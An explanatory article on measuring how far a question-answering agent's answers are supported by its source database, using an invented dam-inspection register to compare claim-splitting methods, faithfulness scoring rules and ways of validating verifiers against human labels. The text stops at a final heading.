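# Measuring whether a question-answering agent's answers are supported by its source database

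## What it means for a database to support an answer

A question-answering agent is a language model that uses software tools to search a body of records and writes an answer from what it finds. Such agents now answer questions about case law, company files and clinical guidance. *MAM-AI* (2026), for example, describes an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that answers questions on maternal and newborn health from medical guidelines. Users want to know what the records contain, but one sentence of a well-written answer may restate a guideline while the next comes from the model's training, and users can't tell which is which by reading the answer. Measuring support therefore requires splitting the answer into separate claims and checking each one against the records.

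A question-answering agent works in steps. *ORBITAI* (Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues, 2026) tested one on an invented office with three documents, sixteen tasks and sixteen chat messages. Suppose a user wants to know who owns the document-export feature and when it is due. A project document names the owner, but only the task tracker has the date. The agent works out what it needs, searches the documents, queries the task table, reads the results, and either looks again or writes its answer. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* (2026) describes this loop as an extension of retrieval-augmented generation, a simpler arrangement in which a system fetches passages and the model then writes from them. Many agents also attach citations, which link a sentence to the record meant to support it.

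The *source database* is the whole body of records. A *record* is one entry in it, such as a passage, a document or a row of a table. The *retrieved records* are those the agent fetched for one question, usually a small part of the database. The *trace* is the log of the agent's searches, queries, fetched records and final answer. Without a complete trace, nobody can tell what information the agent had. The experiments in *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on a research assistant that groups can host themselves, had this problem. The judge could check answers only against the logged passages, but some stages of retrieval did not log theirs, and the comparison gave a null result on two of the underlying models across three separate runs.

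### A register of dam inspections

Take an invented register with four records. (An abutment is the valley side that a dam butts against.)

| Record | Dam | Inspection | Rating | Note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | Alder | May 2024 | Fair | "seepage at left abutment; repair may be needed" |
| D2 | Alder | June 2021 | Satisfactory | |
| D3 | Birch | August 2024 | Poor | |
| D4 | Cedar | September 2023 | Poor | |

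A user asks what condition Alder Dam is in and which dams have a poor rating. The agent's search returns D1, D2 and D3 and misses D4. The answer it then writes makes five *claims*, a claim being the smallest statement in an answer that someone can check on its own:

- C1: Alder received a fair rating in May 2024.
- C2: Alder received a satisfactory rating in 2021.
- C3: Alder's seepage needs repair.
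- C4: Alder dates from 1962.
- C5: Birch is the only dam in the register with a poor rating.

All five read equally well, but only C1 and C2 are fine. The other three each have a different problem, and C4 has one even though it is true.

### The attribution test

Under the usual test, a source supports a claim X if a generic hearer would affirm the sentence "According to this source, X". The test comes from Rashkin and colleagues, who named it "attributable to identified sources". *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) applies it to search engines that write cited answers.

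The hearer may use the question and the rest of the answer to work out what a claim means, such as which dam "it" refers to, but may not use outside facts to decide whether the records support it. Several records can go into the blank together. For example, D1 and D2 together show that Alder's rating fell between 2021 and 2024, although D1 alone does not.

"According to D1, Alder received a fair rating in May 2024" passes easily, and so does C2 with D2 in the blank. "According to D1, Alder's seepage needs repair" does not pass, because the inspector wrote only that repair *may* be needed. Dropping "may" turns a possible repair into a definite one. Errors like C3 are easy to miss because D1 concerns the same dam and the same seepage, and nearly every word matches. This overlap makes D1 closely related to C3, but it is a poor guide to whether D1 supports C3. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz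 Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, warn that the label "attribution metric" covers both scores for topical relatedness and scores meant to predict human judgements of support.

C4 fails because no record can fill the blank. The register has no field for the year of construction, and the model presumably learned the 1962 date in training.

The *verifier* is the person or system that applies the test. It can be a human reader, a trained classifier or an *LLM judge*, which is a language model that grades answers. *Faithfulness* is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved records support. In *MAM-AI*, an answer is unfaithful if it contradicts the context or adds something the context does not support. C3 and C4 are additions. A claim that Alder had a satisfactory rating in May 2024 would be a contradiction.

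Leaving something out does not make an answer less faithful, and neither does *withholding*, which means saying that the database does not answer all or part of a question. If the agent had written that the register gives no construction year, its answer would have been no less faithful. Gupta and colleagues point out that an agent that says it lacks evidence can therefore be perfectly faithful and still fail a question that the database does answer.

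### Supported and true

*Correctness* is agreement with the facts, or with a reference answer that stands in for them, whatever the records contain. It is a separate property from support, and the two combine in four ways. (A *preference vote*, a judge's choice of the better of two answers, need not track either of them.)

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | C1: Alder received a fair rating in May 2024. | C2, if a clerk had typed the wrong year into D2: Alder received a satisfactory rating in 2021. |
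| Unsupported | C4: Alder dates from 1962. | C4 with its digits swapped: Alder dates from 1926. |

In the top right cell, the agent has done its job. The error is in the register, so the fix is to correct D2 rather than change the agent.

For a benchmark in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) gave language models a computed summary of a neighbourhood, called a brief, and labelled each claim they made about the place by its source and correctness. In a worked example, the brief lists 79 restaurants but the answer has "over 90", which Perez labels brief-false. The answer also correctly places the spot in the Marais district of Paris, which the brief does not mention, and Perez labels this recall. Three metro stations that appear nowhere in the brief count as hallucination. These labels separate misreadings of the brief from inventions, which a single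 score for the whole answer cannot do. Perez checks claims drawn from the brief against the brief itself, so an accurate copy of a wrong population figure would count as brief-true. "Brief-false" therefore does not match the top right cell of the table above, and in the terms used here "over 90 restaurants" is unsupported.

The bottom left cell is the contested one, and many answers fall into it. Oumi, an AI startup, compared Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers at the top of its search results, with the web pages they link to. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, accuracy improved between two generations of Google's model, but the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3. Links to the open web are a looser kind of source than the records of one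 database, so these percentages are weak evidence about an agent that answers from a dam register. But since accuracy improved while support got worse, it is hard to argue that accuracy can stand in for support.

C4 counts against the agent even if it is true, mainly because the user wanted information from the register. Someone who reads "Alder dates from 1962" in an answer about the register will assume that the register records a construction year, and may copy the date into a safety report on that assumption. If the agent had wrongly written 1926, the reader could not tell from the answer. Checking the date requires another source, and the agent was supposed to save the reader that work. The register's keepers can correct a bad record, but they can't correct a date stored in a model's weights.

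Liu and colleagues want a source for every generated statement about the external world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because they argue that what seems obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. They make exceptions for things such as a system's remarks about itself and its questions to the user.

If an answer defines an abutment and the inspection register does not, the definition is unsupported. This rule can reasonably be criticised as too strict, since the definition helps the reader and nobody expects to find it in a register. Perez told the models they could draw on general knowledge wherever the brief was silent. But the criticism concerns how heavily to penalise such claims, not how to classify them. The agent can avoid most of the harm by marking the definition as its own addition, so that the reader does not attribute it to the register.

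### Two yardsticks

C5 is harder to judge. A verifier given only D1, D2 and D3 would find one poor rating, Birch's, and nothing that contradicts C5. Many verifiers would pass it. A stricter one would object, correctly, that three records cannot show what the rest of the register holds, but even that verifier could not tell from them that C5 is false. Checking against the whole register shows that it is, because D4 gives Cedar a poor rating too.

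The retrieved records and the database are therefore different standards of support, and the database can also support a claim that the retrieved records do not. Suppose the agent had written that Cedar received a poor rating in September 2023, without ever fetching D4. The register would support that claim, but the retrieved records would not. The agent would have guessed or remembered the rating and happened to be right.

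*Generate but Verify* (Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, 2025) attributes unfaithful answers to errors of retrieval or errors of generation. C3 is purely an error of generation, because the agent had D1 and overstated it. C5 involved both errors, since the search missed D4 and the agent then made a claim about the whole register that the search did not justify. If the agent had written "Birch is the only dam with a poor rating among the records found", the claim would have been supported by either standard.

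A search can miss evidence that the database holds. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence*, measured this on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations. One memory system, NEMORI, had stored nearly all of the original conversation, but the material it retrieved covered all the necessary evidence for only 68.8% of the questions. When coverage was complete, about 93% of the answers were right. A different retrieval method raised complete coverage to 92.8% using the same store, so the store already held most of the missing evidence. A verifier who saw only NEMORI's retrieved material could not have known that the store held this evidence.

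Gupta and colleagues found a more obvious error. The agent, running on the small model Llama 3.2, called the task-lookup tool and then reported that the document-export task did not exist, although it was in the database with Priya as its owner. Like C5, this is a claim about what the whole database contains, so refuting it requires access to the whole database.

Finding omissions also requires comparing the answer with the whole database, because checking the claims in an answer cannot reveal which ones are missing. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) tests models on Formula 1 and weather, comparing their answers with a complete list of the relevant facts. On the Formula 1 benchmark, the frontier model with the best score for its individual claims covered only 46% of the relevant facts, and the ranking of the models changed when coverage was included. Such a list can be compiled, at least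 in principle, for a bounded database such as a register of dams, but not for the open web. This is one of the few respects in which an agent with a bounded database is easier to assess than a search engine.

*Grounding* is the wider property that an answer's support comes from the source database, through records that the agent found and was entitled to use. Many papers use the word more narrowly. *MuninAI* uses it to mean the fraction of claims that the model's own retrieved passages support, and Ding and colleagues similarly ask whether the provided evidence supports each claim. Both uses mean the same thing as faithfulness. The wider sense matters because a retrieved record may not be the right one to use. *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* lists stale, irrelevant and incomplete documents among possible search results.

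*Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, calls a response "grounded" only if its key propositions make valid references to relevant legal documents. A response is "misgrounded" if it misinterprets a source it cites or if the source does not apply, as with a ruling from the wrong jurisdiction, even if the tool reports that ruling accurately. Similarly, if the agent used only D2 from the dam register to answer a question about Alder's present condition, "satisfactory" would accurately report D2's rating, but a later inspection had already replaced that rating.

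## Scoring an answer claim by claim

The attribution test checks a single claim, but most answers make several, some of which pass while others fail. The standard way to score a whole answer is to split it into claims, make each claim understandable on its own, test each against the retrieved records, and calculate the share that pass.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed the method on biographies. They asked three systems to write about 183 people, and human annotators broke each biography into "atomic facts", short sentences that each convey one piece of information. Other annotators then checked every relevant fact against English Wikipedia. The score of one biography is

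supported facts / all facts

and a system's FActScore is the average over its biographies, leaving out any it declined to write. ChatGPT scored 58.3%. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%.

Splitting an answer into claims is useful because single sentences are often only partly right. About 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. If one error fails the whole text, a biography with two thirds of its facts supported scores zero, the same as one with a tenth supported.

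*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to retrieved records. A language model is first prompted to turn each sentence of an answer into statements. In a second prompt, it is asked to decide whether the retrieved text supports each statement, giving a short explanation before each yes or no. The score is again the number of supported statements divided by the total. Nobody has to write a reference answer, so a team can score any answer it has saved with the retrieved records.

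To test the score, Es and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions on 50 Wikipedia pages twice, once with the page and once without, and asked people which answer was more faithful. The answer with the higher score was the one people chose 95% of the time. When ChatGPT was asked to mark the answers out of ten instead, its marks matched people's choices 72% of the time. The comparison was easy, though, because one of the two answers was written without the page.

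The formula assumes that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the pieces of information in the source neither conflict nor overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, restates these assumptions. The dam register doesn't fit any of them well. Readers can disagree about how far D1 supports C3, and a needed repair matters more than a rating from 2021. D1 and D2 also give the same dam different ratings, which is harmless only if each claim includes its date.

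### Splitting without changing the meaning

A careless split can introduce errors that the agent never made. Suppose the agent correctly wrote that Alder's seepage *may* need repair. If the splitter drops "may", the verifier will reject the claim and the agent will lose marks.

*CREDENCE* (2026) sets four requirements for a list of claims: each makes at most one checkable assertion, together they cover the sentence, every person or thing in the sentence appears somewhere, and no two are near-paraphrases. The annotation guide in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) adds that a split must preserve any causal, temporal, comparative or conditional relation in the original sentence. That last requirement is the one that very small claims tend to break. Take a false sentence about Alder: "It was satisfactory in 2024 and fair in 2021." A splitter that wants the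 smallest possible pieces might produce these:

- Alder received a satisfactory rating.
- Alder received a fair rating.
- Alder had an inspection in 2021.
- Alder had an inspection in 2024.

The register supports all four claims, so the answer scores 1.00 even though its two years are swapped. If the answer is instead split into two claims, each pairing a rating with the year the answer gives for it, it scores 0.00.

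*The Warrant Gap* (2026) discusses an earlier proposal for "molecular facts", which are small but keep enough context to be understood alone. On this view, neither the largest nor the smallest unit is ideal. The paper tests a variant that checks each small fact a second time alongside the full original claim, which should help with cases like the swapped years.

The model that splits an answer into claims should not see the database records. In *Averaging Bias* (2026), the model that splits summaries never gets the source document, so it can only restate what the summary says, not correct it.

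With a decent prompt, models split ordinary prose into claims well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 automatically extracted claims by hand. One misstated the original response, 13 needed surrounding text to make sense, and the extraction had missed three other claims. The claims came from only 15 responses, so the check could easily have missed rarer faults. Still, this evidence suggests that when a score seems wrong, it makes sense to check other steps before the splitter.

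Testing can fail in a similar way when the verifier compares a claim with only one document at a time. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), which studied answers that draw on text, images, audio and video, used this method because the retrieved documents would not all fit into the model's input. On the register, such a verifier would reject "Alder's rating fell between 2021 and 2024", because neither D1 nor D2 supports the claim alone.

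### One answer, four scores

Even with the claims fixed, the score depends on what counts as a pass. A recent variant comes from Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *WINSYN*, who generated four collections of invented workplace emails and tested two agents on questions about them. Their judge marks each claim as supported, partially supported or unsupported. "Partially supported" means that the retrieved text has related evidence but does not fully confirm the claim. The score is

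(supported + 0.5 × partially supported) / all claims

Other tools only look for contradictions. The table applies four rules to the five claims about the dams. C3 and C5 count as partly supported because D1 mentions a possible repair and D3 gives Birch a poor rating.

| Claim | Strict support | Half credit | No contradiction in retrieved records | No contradiction in whole register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
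| C1: Alder fair in May 2024 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C2: Alder satisfactory in 2021 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C3: seepage needs repair | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| C4: Alder dates from 1962 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C5: Birch the only poor rating | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | **2/5 = 0.40** | **3/5 = 0.60** | **5/5 = 1.00** | **4/5 = 0.80** |

The four scores for the same answer range from 0.40 to 1.00, and a developer could publish any of them as "faithfulness".

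Strict support is the rule closest to the attribution test. The Ragas library still uses it. Its documentation page, *Faithfulness*, requires that a verifier can infer each claim from the retrieved text. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) is equally strict but distinguishes between kinds of failure. Its verifier labels each claim supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and only supported claims pass. This verifier sees a reference answer as well as the retrieved evidence, so "supported" may partly mean "correct".

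The argument for half credit is that C3 is closer to the records than C4, and the score should reflect that. But an average hides the difference, because two overstated claims earn one point, the same as one supported claim and one invented claim. Half credit also overrates C5, which is false. Min and colleagues object to partial-support labels because their definition may be subjective and annotators may disagree about them. They hoped to avoid such labels by splitting sentences into smaller facts. That often works, but it can't help with C3, which is already a single assertion and is stronger than its source. Publishing the counts (two supported, two partly supported, one unsupported) solves most of these problems with no extra work.

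The contradiction rules are much weaker. C4 passes because nothing in D1, D2 or D3 contradicts it, and an invented year would pass for the same reason. The score in the third column can also fall when the search improves. If the agent had fetched D4 and written the same five claims, its score would have fallen from 1.00 to 0.80.

Contradictions are still worth counting, but separately. A claim that the database contradicts is a worse failure than one it has no information about, and only the last column shows that C5 is contradicted.

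### Answers written without any records

In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Bal and Puhan (2026) encountered the contradiction rule while comparing five ways of searching 40,181 passages derived from PubMed, the index of medical literature. For each of 250 questions from the biomedical benchmark BioASQ, GPT-4o-mini wrote an answer from ten retrieved passages and then graded it. As a baseline, the model also answered every question without passages.

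| Condition | Faithfulness | Answer relevancy |
|---|---|---|
| Five retrieval methods | 0.893 to 0.902 | 0.658 to 0.701 |
| No records | 0.978 | 0.287 |

The answers with nothing behind them got the best faithfulness score. The confidence intervals do not overlap, so this was not chance.

Bal and Puhan traced the result to their scoring tool, the open-source library DeepEval, which checks whether claims contradict the retrieved text. When no text is retrieved, claims have nothing to contradict, so nearly all of them pass. Under strict support, the same answers would have scored close to zero because an empty set of records cannot support any claim.

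Bal and Puhan call the 0.978 a measurement artefact and advise reading faithfulness alongside answer relevancy. The advice is sound but does not go far enough, because the rule that inflated the baseline also produced the other five scores. They suggest that the uniformly high scores with retrieval show that their prompt, which told the model to use only the passages, effectively suppresses hallucination. The scores can't show that, because a model that mixed facts from its training into every answer would also have scored well, as long as those facts did not contradict the passages.

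The two rules are easy to confuse. Bal and Puhan's methods section defines faithfulness as whether the context supports every claim, but their tool did not apply that strict rule. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) had already pointed out that DeepEval's faithfulness measure emphasises contradictions, unlike Ragas's measure of the same name. DeepEval's own documentation is inconsistent. Its *Faithfulness* page counts a claim as truthful if it contradicts nothing in the retrieved text, and an option to fail ambiguous claims is off by default. But according to the questions and answers at the bottom of that page, a true claim absent from the retrieved text counts as unfaithful, so C4 would pass under the first definition and fail under the second.

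The library also has a newer mode in which a separate model, Jev, grades the answer as a whole rather than claim by claim. The grade is based on three questions, which cover support, contradictions and how much of the answer has a basis in the records. The support question has double weight. Changing one setting therefore changes the scoring rule but not the metric's name.

Scoring a few answers against an empty set of records quickly shows which rule a tool applies. If the result is near 1.00, the tool marks down only the claims that the records contradict.

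### Claim size, length and padding

Because the score is an average over claims, it changes with the number and size of the claims even when the support does not. Suppose a splitter divides C1 and C2 into three smaller claims each (a dam, a rating, a date) and leaves the other three whole. Strict support rises from 2/5 to 6/9, or 0.67. If the agent had instead put its five claims into three sentences (C1 with C2, C3 with C4, and C5 alone), and the verifier passed only fully supported sentences, the score would be 1/3. Two systems' scores are therefore comparable only if the same splitter, with the same prompt, has processed both systems' answers.

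Scoring by claim or by sentence can produce very different results. *Averaging Bias* found an average of 4.7 claims per sentence in one set of summaries and 5.0 in another. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, and errors are independent, a sentence with five claims has only a 77% chance of being free of errors (0.95⁵). Both figures are correct, but "95% supported" and "77% supported" would give managers very different impressions.

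The same arithmetic lowers the scores of long answers whenever the measure is the share of answers with no unsupported claim. Li and colleagues, who studied agents' memory of long conversations, audited four memory systems' answers to 240 questions. A judge that did not know which system had written each answer checked every claim against the database of original conversations, not against what the system had retrieved. An answer was "fully grounded" if the conversations supported all its checkable claims. The judge also separated core claims, which make up the answer itself, from the explanations around it.

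The table's "expected" column shows the share of answers that would be free of errors if mistakes fell at random. It is the share of supported claims raised to the power of the average number of claims per answer.

| System | Claims per answer | Claims supported | Fully grounded, expected | Fully grounded, measured | Core claims only, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEMORI | 4.90 | 91.2% | 64% | 62.2% | 76.7% |
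| MemR³ | 5.75 | 92.5% | 64% | 66.4% | 75.8% |
| QEMem | 2.73 | 89.6% | 74% | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| SimpleMem | 2.38 | 93.3% | 85% | 82.3% | 82.3% |

QEMem, the system Li and colleagues built, beat NEMORI by 15.5 points and MemR³ by 11.3 on full answers. On core claims alone, its leads shrank to 2.6 and 3.5 points, and neither was statistically significant. QEMem also had the lowest rate of support per claim of the four systems. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and conclude that their system did better mainly by adding fewer unsupported explanations. The expected column is consistent with that conclusion, since a rough calculation from length and the claim rate comes within four points of every measured figure.

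The 15.5 points still reflect a real effect on users, who meet more unsupported statements when they read NEMORI's longer answer. But a developer who wants to know whether the system gets the answer itself right should look at the core claims. If the goal is fewer errors on the page, the developer could ask for shorter answers.

Claims can also become less accurate as an answer gets longer. Min and colleagues found that, for all three systems, facts near the end of a biography were markedly less accurate than those near the beginning. They suggest that models learn basic facts such as nationality better because these appear more often on the web, and that early errors lead to later ones. An agent that writes from retrieved records depends less on what it learned in training, but PerplexityAI had a search engine and showed the same decline.

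An average over claims has the opposite weakness, since adding safe claims raises the score without correcting the bad ones. If the agent adds five accurate details from the retrieved records, such as the month in which an inspector visited Birch, its strict score rises from 2/5 to 7/10. With 25 such details the score reaches 27/30, or 0.90, although the answer still contains C3, C4 and C5, which are now harder to find.

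The judge used by Sutradhar and colleagues marks common knowledge and trivially true statements as supported, so an agent can pad its answer even with statements that aren't in the records. "Dams need regular inspection" would get a full point. The exemption keeps the checker from failing statements like "Paris is in France", which would annoy users and find nothing useful. It would be safer to leave such statements out of both the numerator and the denominator, so that they don't affect the score.

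An agent can also raise its score by making fewer claims. An answer containing only C1 would score 1.00 but leave half the question unanswered. Min and colleagues acknowledge this problem with FActScore, which measures precision (how much of what the model wrote is right) but not recall (how much of what it should have written is there).

A team can combine results from several answers by averaging the answers' scores or by pooling their claims. Suppose one answer makes a single supported claim and another is the dam answer, with two supported claims out of five. The average of the two scores is 0.70, while pooling gives three supported claims out of six, or 0.50. FActScore averages by answer, which gives short answers as much influence as long ones. Pooling counts each claim equally, so a few very long answers can dominate the result.

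### What the score leaves out

Sutradhar and colleagues measure omissions directly with a *completeness* score, the share of distinct points in a reference answer that the agent's answer covers. A reference answer to the question about the dams would have three points: Alder is in fair condition, Birch is in poor condition, and Cedar is in poor condition. The agent covered two of them, so its completeness is 0.67.

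Two agents answered questions on the four email collections: a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and searching, and an adaptation of Onyx, an open-source research agent. Across the eight combinations of agent and collection, faithfulness stayed between 0.879 and 0.933, while completeness ranged from 0.414 to 0.672. The answers were nearly always close to the retrieved emails but often left out about half of what the user needed. Faithfulness also barely differed between the agents, although ReAct's answers were more complete on all four collections and Onyx's kept more closely to the question.

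That second quality is *relevance*, which Sutradhar and colleagues calculate as the share of statements that help to answer the question. Relevance penalizes padding, so 25 accurate details about inspection dates would lower it while raising faithfulness. Es and colleagues measure relevance without a reference answer. A language model sees only the answer and writes several questions that the answer might be responding to. The score is the average similarity between those questions and the real one, calculated from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. If the answer strays from the question, the generated questions tend to be less similar to the real one, and the score falls. The score doesn't measure whether the answer is true.

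Sutradhar and colleagues combine these measures into one score, with weights of 0.30 each for completeness and *soundness* (the share of assertions that the judge does not mark as incorrect), 0.15 each for relevance and faithfulness, and 0.10 for readability. They say the weights reflect their own view of what matters to the person asking. An agent that gave a perfect answer from memory, without opening the database, could score 0.85. That is too high for an agent meant to report what a database contains, and a minimum score for faithfulness would be better than a small weight.

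An answer can also be faithful and relevant but too vague to be useful. "Alder's condition has declined in recent years" follows from D1 and D2 and addresses the question, but an engineer needs the rating and the date. *Specificity* is the presence of such details. Which details matter depends on the field, and *SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a measure of specificity for natural hazards. Its system answers questions from about 600,000 climate-related records, using the five most relevant abstracts for each question. The test set has 1,412 questions with answers, covering 40 professions and seven hazards, including hurricanes, droughts and ice storms. A typical question asks what makes a city's power supply vulnerable to a given hazard.

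The measure splits an answer into claims and checks each claim for four kinds of detail: hazard, location, time frame and intensity. Three LLM judges vote on each detail. "Yes" means the claim states the detail and the records confirm it, "no" means the claim states it but the records do not confirm it, and "n/a" means the claim does not mention it. For each kind of detail, the score is the share of "yes" among the claims that mention it. The overall score is a weighted average of these four scores, with weights of 0.6 for hazard, 0.2 for location, and 0.1 each for time frame and intensity.

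For example, an answer might mention hazards, two locations and one time frame, but not intensity. If the records confirm every hazard and one location but not the time frame, the score excludes intensity and equals (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.9, or about 0.78.

The formula ignores details that an answer leaves out, a flaw its designers do not discuss. An answer that names the hazard correctly but gives no place, time or intensity scores 0.6/0.6, a perfect 1.00. Adding a location can only keep that score the same or lower it. The formula is still useful for measuring how reliable the stated details are, but reporting how many claims mention each kind of detail would show when a high score comes from vague answers.

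Shomee and colleagues have another test that catches vagueness. They change the hazard or place in a question and measure how much the answer changes. It should change a lot, but stay almost the same when the question is only reworded. Both models they tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, gave stable answers to reworded questions. Gemini's answers changed less when the hazard or place changed, which Shomee and colleagues read as a sign that they were more generic. Gemini scored higher on one of the relevance measures (7.08 against 6.69), but GPT-4o's answers were more specific, so a team that optimised for relevance alone could end up with the vaguer model.

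An answer can look relevant by repeating the words of the question. Shomee and colleagues therefore add a masking step to the relevance method of Es and colleagues. Before the model reconstructs the question, another prompt replaces words that would give it away, such as "electrical grid", with a placeholder. They also estimate *context utilisation*, or how much the answer relied on the retrieved material, by removing one retrieved claim at a time and measuring how much less probable the answer becomes. On average the model's confidence fell by 1% to 2%. GPT-4o and Gemini do not provide the probabilities needed for this, so Shomee and colleagues used smaller open models instead. The figures therefore describe those models' reliance on the evidence more directly than that of the models that wrote the answers.

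People found some of these details hard to judge. Ten annotators checked 50 answers, with two annotators per answer. The pairs agreed on the hazard 92% of the time and on the location 86%, but on the time frame only 52%. One answer predicted effects over the "next 30–50 years", a range that appears nowhere in the retrieved abstracts. The annotators accepted it because the answer gave a time frame, while GPT-4o marked it "n/a" as too vague. The small open model Qwen3-8B marked it "no", which is correct under the attribution test.

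## Deciding whether a record supports a claim

Each of these scores is a count of a verifier's decisions, and verifiers make mistakes. If a verifier passes most unsupported claims, an agent that often makes them will still get a high faithfulness score. A team therefore needs to know how often its verifier passes unsupported claims and how often it rejects supported ones.

### People, classifiers and language models

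A human verifier reads a claim and the records and chooses a label, usually "supported" or "unsupported". Good results depend on clear instructions. In *ragR*, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) had two people label 383 statements from a question-answering system's answers. Their instructions were to use only the text on the screen, accept paraphrases, and rely on the most literal evidence in unclear cases. Working separately, they agreed on 95% to 96% of the statements. But human verifiers are slow and expensive, so they are mainly used to test an automatic verifier on a sample.

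An *entailment classifier* is a small language model trained only to judge whether one text entails another, meaning that anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Given a record and a claim, it estimates the probability that the record supports the claim, and claims above a threshold pass. One such classifier, MiniCheck, was trained on faulty examples written by GPT-4 because few human-labelled ones existed. The company Vectara uses its own classifier, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM), to rank more than 130 language models by how often their summaries contain unsupported material. HallOumi, from Oumi, is larger and also explains each verdict and points to the source sentences behind it.

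An LLM judge reads instructions in ordinary language, the records, and either one claim or a whole answer. It gives a verdict, often with a reason and a quotation from the records. It needs no special training, and a team can change the judging rule by editing the prompt, but small changes in the prompt's wording can also change the results.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compares these verifiers on four sets of summaries that people had already labelled. The table gives each verifier's average *balanced accuracy*, which is the mean of the share of faulty summaries it flags and the share of sound summaries it passes. Guessing scores 50%. For the judges' whole-summary results, the table uses the better of two prompts.

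| Verifier | Parameters | Claim by claim | Whole summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 67.1% | 65.8% |
| MiniCheck, small version | 355 million | 68.8% | 62.5% |
| MiniCheck, large version | 7 billion | 71.2% | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 as judge | 8 billion | 67.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4o as judge | undisclosed | 73.0% | 77.4% |

HHEM is about seventy times smaller than Llama 3.1, but it does about as well on single claims and better on whole summaries, so a small classifier is a sensible choice for a team that has to check millions of claims cheaply. The largest judges did best, though none averaged above 78%. Checking claim by claim helped the two smallest classifiers but not the larger MiniCheck. GPT-4o also did worse when checking claim by claim, but it was given a different prompt for that than for whole summaries, so splitting may not be the cause.

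### Testing a verifier against human labels

To validate a verifier, a team has people label a sample of claims, runs the verifier on the same claims, and compares the results. Suppose people label 100 claims about dams and find that the register supports 90 of them. Two verifiers then check the same claims:

| Human label | Claims | A passes | A rejects | B passes | B rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
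| Supported | 90 | 89 | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| Unsupported | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 | 8 |

*Raw agreement* is the share of claims that the verifier and people label the same way. It is slightly higher for A (89 + 1 = 90%) than for B (81 + 8 = 89%), even though A caught only one of the ten unsupported claims and B caught eight. A verifier that passed every claim without reading it would also reach 90%.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

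kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two raters would agree if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. People call 90% of the claims supported and A passes 98%, so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02, or 0.884. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A's observed agreement is 0.90, so its kappa is (0.90 − 0.884) / (1 − 0.884), or 0.14. The same calculation gives 0.53 for B.

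Sensitivity and specificity show which kind of mistake a verifier makes, which kappa does not. Here *sensitivity* is the share of unsupported claims that the verifier rejects, and *specificity* is the share of supported claims that it passes. (Some papers treat "supported" as the positive class, which swaps the two names.) Verifier A has a sensitivity of 10% and a specificity of 99%, while verifier B has 80% and 90%. Reports should include both figures because they describe the verifier's errors directly and are both needed to correct for those errors.

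Rehman and colleagues compared an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, with two human annotators on answers about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief on social media, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. On the 175 statements about the policy brief, the judge agreed with the annotators 93.1% of the time, but kappa was −0.010 because the judge and the annotators almost never rejected the same statements.

Rehman and colleagues nevertheless describe the agreement as very strong. They point out that kappa can be low simply because one label is rare, and they prefer Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that stays high in such cases (0.926 here). But rarity can't explain this result, because the two annotators labelled the same 175 statements, few of them unsupported, and reached a kappa of 0.615 with each other. The judge was close to useless for finding unsupported statements in this document.

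The gap between raw agreement and kappa is common. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges, including the leading models of April 2026. On MT-Bench, a collection of answer pairs with human preference votes, raw agreement ran from 79% to 85%, while kappa ran from 0.38 to 0.51. Much of this gap probably arises because the raw figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties. The paper instead attributes the gap to chance agreement of about one third, but at that level, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The advice to report kappa is still right, even though this explanation for the gap is wrong.

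Two of their other findings apply to any verifier. First, a verifier can be consistent without being accurate. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when it judged the same pairs again, yet its verdicts depended more on which answer came first than any other judge's did. Second, a good result on one dataset may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench, which has harder questions with objectively correct answers. A team that checks answers about dams should therefore test its verifier on claims about dams.

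### FACTS Grounding

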